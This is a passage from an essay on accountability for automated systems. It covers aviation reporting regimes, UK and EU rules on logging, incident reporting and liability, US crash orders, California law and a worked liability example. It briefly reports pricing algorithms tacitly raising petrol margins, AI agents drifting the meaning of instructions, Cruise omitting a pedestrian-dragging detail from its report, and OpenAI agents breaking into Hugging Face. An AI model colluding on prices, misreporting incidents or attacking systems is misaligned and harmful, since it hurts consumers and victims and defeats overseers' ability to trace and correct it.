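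Something similar may already happen in real markets. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36 percent, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Reid and colleagues also describe groups of AI agents that gradually change the meaning of a term or an instruction as they adapt to one another. Such a case has no initial error, and no agent ever decides on the new meaning.

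Anyone who insists on finding a decisive step in these cases risks picking the wrong one. Language-model judges made a similar mistake in Du and Chen, where they named culprits for accidents that were no one's fault.

### Reporting with and without protection

A car's log may show what its software did, but investigators often depend on people to tell them who made the decisions behind it and why. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* gives several reasons why people in aviation keep quiet. They may fear looking unprofessional, their superiors may not want to hear the news, or they may face prosecution for something they admitted voluntarily. Governments have changed the legal risk several times, which gives some evidence of how it affects reporting.

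In August 2001, Denmark began requiring pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report safety problems, even those that had not led to an accident. The law made these reports confidential and barred prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that anyone who breaks this confidentiality can be punished.

Over the next two years, reports of problems during flight operations rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports. About 870 concerned air traffic control, including a type of problem that people had not reported before. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have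 entered a runway by mistake, and the authority and service providers took action.

Denmark introduced the protection and the duty to report at the same time, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the figures. People no longer risked prosecution for mistakes they reported, but they broke the law and could be punished if they kept silent.

A Dutch case suggests that a prosecution can discourage people from reporting errors even if nobody is punished. In 1998, the crew of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned a take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in Flight International that controllers then filed 50 percent fewer incident reports. The figure comes from Eurocontrol, a European air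 traffic agency that wanted more legal protection for controllers, and it concerns a single episode.

In 1968, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered immunity to anyone involved in a near midair collision who reported it, as its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explains. It ended the offer on the last day of 1971 because later reports had only confirmed what it learned from the first year's, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). In 1975 the agency offered immunity again, for a wider range of problems. An agency can end immunity once reports have answered a specific question, but it has to keep immunity in place if it wants reports to reveal new dangers.

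More reports do not necessarily mean safer flying. Swiss reports rose by about 24 percent in 2023, to around 10,000. Swissinfo's *Significantly more civil aviation incidents logged in Switzerland* attributes the longer rise since 2019 partly to a better reporting culture and partly to more air traffic. The Danish action on runways is better evidence of a benefit than the number of reports, because people used what they learned to address a danger.

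Hospitals have adopted similar ideas. At UCLA Health, for example, review committees examine cases of patient harm for patterns across the organisation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*. The example doesn't show whether this approach leads doctors and nurses to report more errors.

The aviation figures may also not apply well to companies that make autonomous systems. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly needs protection for their job and licence. A company may fear losing its permit, its customers or a lawsuit, and it can discourage its engineers from speaking even if the law protects them. Regulators could give the engineers immunity without extending it to the company. When Cruise left out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, regulators could have protected any employee who told them and still fined Cruise.

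### Separating learning from liability

Aviation has mainly responded by giving learning and punishment to different institutions. Under Annex 13, ICAO's international standard for accident investigations, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still hold people responsible, but in separate proceedings.

An organisation's "just culture" policy protects people who make honest mistakes but still allows punishment for recklessness. The FAA's 1975 programme similarly gave no immunity for reckless operations, criminal offences, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or accidents (Get the Flick, *FAA History Lesson*, 2008). Paylor's *Safety Culture* (2007) describes non-punitive reporting as a cornerstone of UK air traffic control's approach to safety.

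Under a just culture policy, someone has to decide whether a particular act should be punished or protected, and that requires the kind of tracing that critics distrust. In the Tempe case, such a policy might punish the operator for using her phone but protect the engineers who designed the braking delay as a precaution, although the delay affected every car that ran the software. Even under a fair policy, frontline workers can receive most of the blame, because their rules are clearer and their breaches are easier to prove.

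The UK plans to extend blame-free investigation to self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to appoint inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm. Establishing blame or liability is no part of that purpose. (Other parts of the Act determine which company answers for a vehicle.)

The inspectors will be able to demand information, enter premises, usually with a warrant, and seize equipment. They will also be able to require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one suspected of an offence, unless regulations provide otherwise. Anyone who obstructs them or knowingly gives them false information can face up to two years in prison. People can thus be punished for concealment during the inquiry without inspectors having to judge the original mistake.

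Their reports may include findings from which readers could infer blame, but may not give an opinion about blame. After a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators could report that a manager had approved a braking delay without adequate tests, but not that the manager was liable for the death.

A separate regulatory scheme will be able to fine companies or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* describes a "data-sharing firewall" that will stop the regulators from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. Each body will normally collect its own evidence. The inspectors will not issue penalties, and their recommendations will not be binding.

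How well this protects witnesses depends partly on rules that ministers have yet to make. The Act makes unauthorised disclosure an offence, but it lets ministers decide by regulation who else may receive the inspectors' information and whether courts may use it. Until ministers settle those rules, an engineer cannot be sure that an admission will stay out of court. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the Act is expected to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

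### More decisions, higher up

Defenders of tracing can accept much of this criticism, but they argue that the mistake is to stop tracing at the operator. They reply that a systemic account still includes decisions, but more of them and by more powerful people. Every row in the Tempe control structure describes someone who could have acted differently or something that people could have designed differently. At Texas City, someone postponed the maintenance, and managers who had the audits chose not to act.

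The same reply applies to the electricity market. No single household's switch mattered, but the people who wrote the market's rules let every household switch on the same night. Reid and colleagues recommend delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and automatic pauses when many agents act together. If each supplier could have accepted only ten new customers a night, A would have stayed within its limit of 40 on the first night and had a day to withdraw its offer. The lack of such a rule passes the but-for test, and unlike the price cut, an engineer would want to fix it.

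This doesn't prove that the people who wrote the rules were at fault, since they may have had no reason to expect a rush. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approved it. The person in that role then has to explain and fix the problem, even if investigators never find a decisive step.

The reply is weaker when harm develops gradually. Complacency, for example, can grow over several years without anyone choosing it. A defender could say that managers decided every month not to check for it. But if every omission counts as a decision, investigators will have far too many to examine unless they know who had a duty to check, as with the forty other machines in the warehouse.

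Defenders also argue that companies may ignore findings that carry no consequences. Texas City supports part of this argument, because managers did nothing after the company was warned. Companies could also ignore the UK inspectors' non-binding recommendations. But Texas City shows only that information was not enough, and leaves open whether a larger fine or a prosecution would have worked.

Punishing a prominent person may not make a system safer either. Boeing dismissed its chief executive after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but quality and safety problems persisted, and in 2024 a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East uses the case to argue that removing one individual rarely addresses the deeper causes. A defender of tracing errors to decisions can answer that dismissing the chief executive does not replace finding and correcting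 the decisions behind the crashes. The article itself warns that leaders who control the account of an accident can use shared responsibility to obscure their own.

### Disagreements about facts and about "cause"

Several of these disagreements are about facts. One is whether people report more when they are protected from punishment, and the Danish and Dutch figures suggest that they do. Another is whether systemic investigations prevent more accidents than searches for a root cause. Answering that would require comparing what happened after each kind of investigation. A third is whether penalties make companies act on what they learn, which the examples of Texas City and Boeing do not settle.

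Diffuse causation is probably more common in some systems than in others. The factory accidents that Du and Chen collected had decisive steps, but harms like the electricity shortage may be more common in markets, where many agents respond to the same prices.

Other disagreements are mainly about the word "cause". Reid and colleagues would say that the shortage had no decisive step, while groups of 50 switches count as causes under the formal definition. Both descriptions fit the events and imply that changing one switch would have made no difference.

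The dispute over root causes is also partly about what the term means. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* uses "causal factors" for what led to a particular incident and "root causes" for what threatens future safety. In that sense, production pressure and poor feedback can be root causes, and someone who looks for them is doing much of what Leveson recommends. If "root cause" instead means the one decision that started everything, Leveson's objection applies fully.

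## What do accountability rules require?

Even if inspectors investigate a crash without assigning blame, somebody has to pay for the victim's injuries, and somebody has to decide whether the vehicles can stay on the road. Lawmakers have four main tools for this. They can make companies record what their systems do, make them report harm, decide who is liable, and decide who has to prove the cause, which matters most when nobody can trace the error.

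| Tool | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | EU AI Act, duty to keep logs | Passed; starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Reporting | EU AI Act, duty to report serious incidents | Passed; probably little effect before December 2027 |
| Reporting | US order on crash reports | In force |
| Liability | UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed; fully in force in late 2027 at the earliest |
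| Liability | California's AB 316 | In force |
| Liability | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Pending |
| Liability | US AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed |
| Proof | EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
| Proof | EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn |

### Duties to record

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

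The logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and major unplanned changes, and monitor how the system works in use. But the article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant, and could probably comply without saving the random seed or the exact settings that investigators need for a replay.

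The only link the article requires between a log entry and a person's decision is the name of whoever checked a match. Other parts of the Act cover earlier decisions by requiring providers to document a system's key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and to keep the documents for ten years after the system goes on sale. Such a rule might have let investigators in Tempe read why Uber chose a one-second braking delay, though not necessarily who approved it.

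The law may let companies delete logs long before an injured person has to sue. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person injured by a defective product has three years to start a claim, counted from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Providers must also keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and a court might decide that this means longer for a dangerous system. If it doesn't, a company could lawfully delete the log of an accident years before the lawsuit. In the Florida case against Tesla, the plaintiffs got the car's data five and a half years after the crash.

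None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and on 2 August 2028 for those that belong to regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Awkwardly, a company that traces a failure to a basic design flaw and redesigns the system may take on all the Act's duties, while a competitor that leaves the same flaw in place does not.

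Most of the machines discussed so far are also outside these rules. The Act leaves cars to EU vehicle law, and the 2026 amendment treats machinery, which would include warehouse robots, similarly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to either. For machinery, the European Commission must add requirements matching the Act's on logs, log retention and incident reports to the machinery rules by August 2028. For cars, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so for now vehicle law determines what a driverless car's recorder contains.

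### Duties to report

A log is of little use to regulators who don't know that anything has gone wrong. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

| Harm | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people in several countries | 2 days |
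| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report can be incomplete, so the provider can't put off reporting because it hasn't finished tracing the error.

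The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as changing log files, overwriting training data and switching off monitoring tools. The rule protects evidence without blocking urgent repairs, because the provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission.

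Under the draft guidance's but-for test, something counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. Indirect causes count too, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis as a result.

In a case like the double command, where neither robot's command passes the but-for test, both suppliers could argue that they have nothing to report. The article itself requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, so authorities could still demand a report from both. The guidance may also change, because Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

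It is unclear how far this duty applies today. The amendment kept Article 73's start date of August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, few providers can be certain that they have to report anything.

If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, it reports to the EU's AI Office rather than to national authorities. In these cases, the amendment lets officials trace decisions by entering the company's premises, copying its records, asking its staff to explain them and ordering it to keep data. Companies that refuse can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of their average daily income or turnover. METR's investigators had no such powers when they examined OpenAI's agents.

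In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag inflated. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles, such as those that cause more than $1,000 of damage, go into a monthly report.

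The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and is looser than the one before it, which gave companies only one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes. It estimates that the changes reduced annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticises the decision to stop requiring companies to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car had to be towed.

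The order does less than the EU rule to make companies look for causes. They have to update a report when they receive important new information, but they don't have to look for it. They can also ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Without these, an outside researcher can count crashes but can rarely tell why one happened.

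Companies may benefit from knowing less about their cars' crashes. A maker that receives detailed data from its cars will learn of more crashes it has to report than one that receives none. NHTSA warns that makers of driver-assistance systems may never hear of some crashes unless the owner tells them. The published figures also omit how far each company's cars drove, so a careful company with good records can look worse than a careless one without them.

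Crash reports also don't establish what a car should have done. *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman, July 2026) reported that the agency was still working on standards for how automated vehicles must behave. Until it finishes them, it will deal with individual problems through recalls and enforcement. Waymo, for example, had recently recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove through construction zones at speed.

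### Deciding who is liable

Britain has chosen the responsible party in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Some vehicles will also have a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over when the vehicle signals them to. While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or dangerous driving. This immunity ends if they fail to take over in the time allowed, and it does not cover other duties, such as insuring the vehicle.

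The regulator can therefore act against the company without finding out which engineer or manager made the mistake. The company has a strong reason to find out for itself, because it could lose its authorisation. It also commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds required information.

The immunity is meant for ordinary owners whose cars are driving themselves, and it removes the moral crumple zone for them, at least in criminal law. It would not have helped the operator in Tempe, who was testing unfinished software and whose job was to watch the road.

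Compensation has separate rules. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not which part of the vehicle went wrong.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, even if nobody told it to do what it did.

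AB 316 does not by itself make the company liable. The defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The law bars companies from using the conclusion of the responsibility-gap argument as a defence, but they can still argue for its premise, that they could not foresee what the machine would do.

Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case is pending. Because the agents left a full written record, the parties may argue less about what the agents did than about what OpenAI should have expected.

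Federal proposals include the AI Agent Accountability Act, which has not become law, and the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court.

### Who has to prove the cause?

Under most of these rules, a victim who sues still has to prove what went wrong, although the evidence is usually on the company's computers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to solve this problem. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

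The directive imposes strict liability, meaning that a manufacturer must pay for the damage its defective product causes even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after it is sold and how it can be expected to interact with other products.

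Software now counts as a product, whether sold separately or as part of a machine, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a component is faulty, the victim can claim full compensation from its maker or from the manufacturer of the whole product.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but they get help. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence is a million lines of log. Courts must then presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

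- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- They presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

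The last rule matters most for trained models, because it means a claimant doesn't have to explain a neural network's choice if nobody can.

Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states may remove this defence. They generally can't argue that a defect appeared only after the sale if it came from a software update under their control, or from the lack of a necessary one. A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. After a crash like the one in Tempe, a claimant would therefore need more evidence than the fact that the company's next version braked in time.

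Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as a customer paying twice because an agent repeated a request.

It also does not help people who have to sue the user of an AI system for negligence. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's rules of proof.

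### A cyclist's claim

Suppose a driverless delivery van that went on sale in the EU in 2027 turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, whose injuries cost her €200,000. If she sues the manufacturer under the directive, her chances of winning depend heavily on the van's log. In practice, an insurer might pay her first and then bring the claim in her place, which the directive allows.

| The manufacturer's log | Probable result |
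|---|---|
| It shows that the software mistook her for a road sign | She can prove the defect and the causal link |
| It shows that she rode through a red light and the van braked at once | The court rejects her claim or reduces the payment |
| The manufacturer has it but refuses to disclose it | The court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it |
| It does not exist | The result depends on other evidence |
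| It is complete, but nobody can explain why the software mistook her for a sign | She can still win, because she doesn't have to prove the reason |

The first and last rows lead to the same payment, although engineers know much more in the first. The court asks whether the van was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A van that drives into a visible cyclist is probably not, whatever happened inside the neural network. The manufacturer therefore pays for an unexplained error, if the cyclist can show there was one.

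Without a log, she may be unable to show that. The directive requires a company to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes anything the company never recorded. It is also unclear whether a court would treat deleting a log after six months as a failure to disclose. She might instead rely on a witness or a security camera. If the video shows the van turning into her in broad daylight, the court can presume a defect from the obvious malfunction.

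Now suppose it was dark and nobody saw the crash. She says her lights were on and the van turned without warning. The manufacturer suggests that a parked truck hid her until it was too late. A court could accept that the technology makes proof excessively difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. She might fail even if the software did mistake her for a sign.

If the van was required to carry a recorder and didn't have a working one, the cyclist could also argue that the van should be presumed defective. The directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, but only if the rule is meant to protect against the damage the victim suffered. The manufacturer would reply that a recorder helps people investigate collisions and does not prevent them. If safety depends on tracing errors, the cyclist has a good answer, because recorders help prevent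 later collisions. Courts have not yet had to choose between these views.

The manufacturer cannot reduce the cyclist's compensation by showing that others contributed to the crash. If the city had painted the cycle lane badly, she would still get the full amount, and the manufacturer could try to recover part of it from the city under national law. Formal shares of responsibility, such as Shapley shares, may matter in that later dispute, but she doesn't have to wait for it to be settled.

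### Contracts that move the bill

The manufacturer may also want to recover its money from the supplier of the perception software. The directive allows this but leaves the details to national law, and contracts between the companies can limit the amount. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at €20,000, the manufacturer pays the other €180,000, even if the log proves that the supplier's software alone was at fault.

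The directive has a special rule for small software companies that lets a manufacturer using their software agree by contract not to recover anything from them. No contract can limit what the injured cyclist receives.

Companies that sell access to AI models commonly have standard terms that cap their own liability, promise little about accuracy and make the customer responsible for checking the results. These terms are reasonable if the customer chose a risky use that the supplier could not have known about. They make less sense if the error lies in the model, which the customer usually can't inspect. Like the reviewer who formally approves 300 changes a day, the customer is then responsible for checks they can't properly carry out.

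A cap can also mean that the company with more reason to trace an error is less able to do so. In the example, the manufacturer has €180,000 at stake but may not have access to the supplier's code or training data. The supplier has access but saves at most €20,000 by preventing such a claim.

The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This rule applies from December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking it. A contract could go further by requiring the supplier to keep versions and logs for as long as anyone can sue, and by including a formula for dividing the cost, like the one Aryan and colleagues propose.

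### What reason to trace is left?

Strict liability and presumptions help victims get paid when nobody can trace the error. Companies may then pay and stop looking for the cause, depending on how much an investigation would save them.

A manufacturer that pays for every injury has a financial reason to remove defects that cause many of them. If a defect injures ten people a year at €200,000 each, it costs the manufacturer €2 million a year, and spending €1 million to trace and repair it pays off within six months. If a defect injures one person every two years, it costs only €100,000 a year, and the same work would take ten years to pay off. The manufacturer will probably compensate the victims and leave the defect alone.

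An economist might defend that choice because the money could prevent more injuries elsewhere. But this argument works only if compensation reflects the full harm, which is doubtful when someone dies. It also leaves out what others could learn from an investigation. Competitors' vehicles may have the same rare defect, but the company that pays for the investigation gets no share of what they save. A fleet could also have a hundred rare defects that together injure 50 people a year, even if no single defect is worth tracing alone. Several might have a common cause that one repair could fix, but nobody would know this without tracing some of them.

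The incentive to keep records is a separate matter. Suppose the manufacturer faces 100 claims of €200,000 each, and its vans were really defective in 60 of the crashes. With perfect logs, it loses those 60 claims and pays €12 million. Without logs, the cost depends on how readily courts presume a defect:

| Records | Claims the manufacturer loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect logs | 60 | €12 million |
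| No logs, courts presume a defect readily | 80 | €16 million |
| No logs, courts presume a defect reluctantly | 40 | €8 million |

Logs save the company €4 million in one case and cost it €4 million in the other. Companies therefore gain from keeping good records only if courts would otherwise hold them liable more often than their products are at fault. A presumption strong enough to have this effect will sometimes make a company pay for a crash it did not cause, but the company can avoid that by keeping the log that would clear it.

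Strict liability helps with tracing errors because it gives a company less reason to hide what its managers knew. Under negligence rules, a company may have to pay because its managers knew of a danger, so a frank internal report can be the most damaging document in the case. The company may also face punitive damages, as Tesla did in Florida. Under strict liability, it owes an injured person the same compensation whether it knew or not, so it has less to lose from an honest investigation. This partly answers the objection that the threat of liability makes people hide what investigators need, though managers may still fear prosecution, fines or dismissal.

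Public compensation funds preserve much less incentive. The directive lets member states use them when no company can be held liable or the liable company has gone bankrupt. A taxpayer-financed fund would help the cyclist who has no witness, but it would give manufacturers no reason to improve their vans. Under the directive, the money should preferably come from other sources. If manufacturers paid a levy that rose with the number of unexplained crashes, each would again have a reason to explain its own crashes.

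Liability also does little to spread what a company learns. Under the directive, member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, but a company that settles can pay the victim without disclosing the cause. Reporting duties partly fill this gap, and the EU's duty to investigate does so more than the US order.

The European rules are weakest when a log is missing. A company can delete a log after six months, long before the deadline for suing, and a court may then be unable to treat the missing log as a refusal to disclose. Lawmakers could require companies to keep the logs of any reported accident until that deadline passes, and let courts presume a defect if a required log is missing. The cyclist who was hit in the dark would then have a much better chance of compensation, and the manufacturer would have a strong reason to keep the evidence engineers need to find the error.
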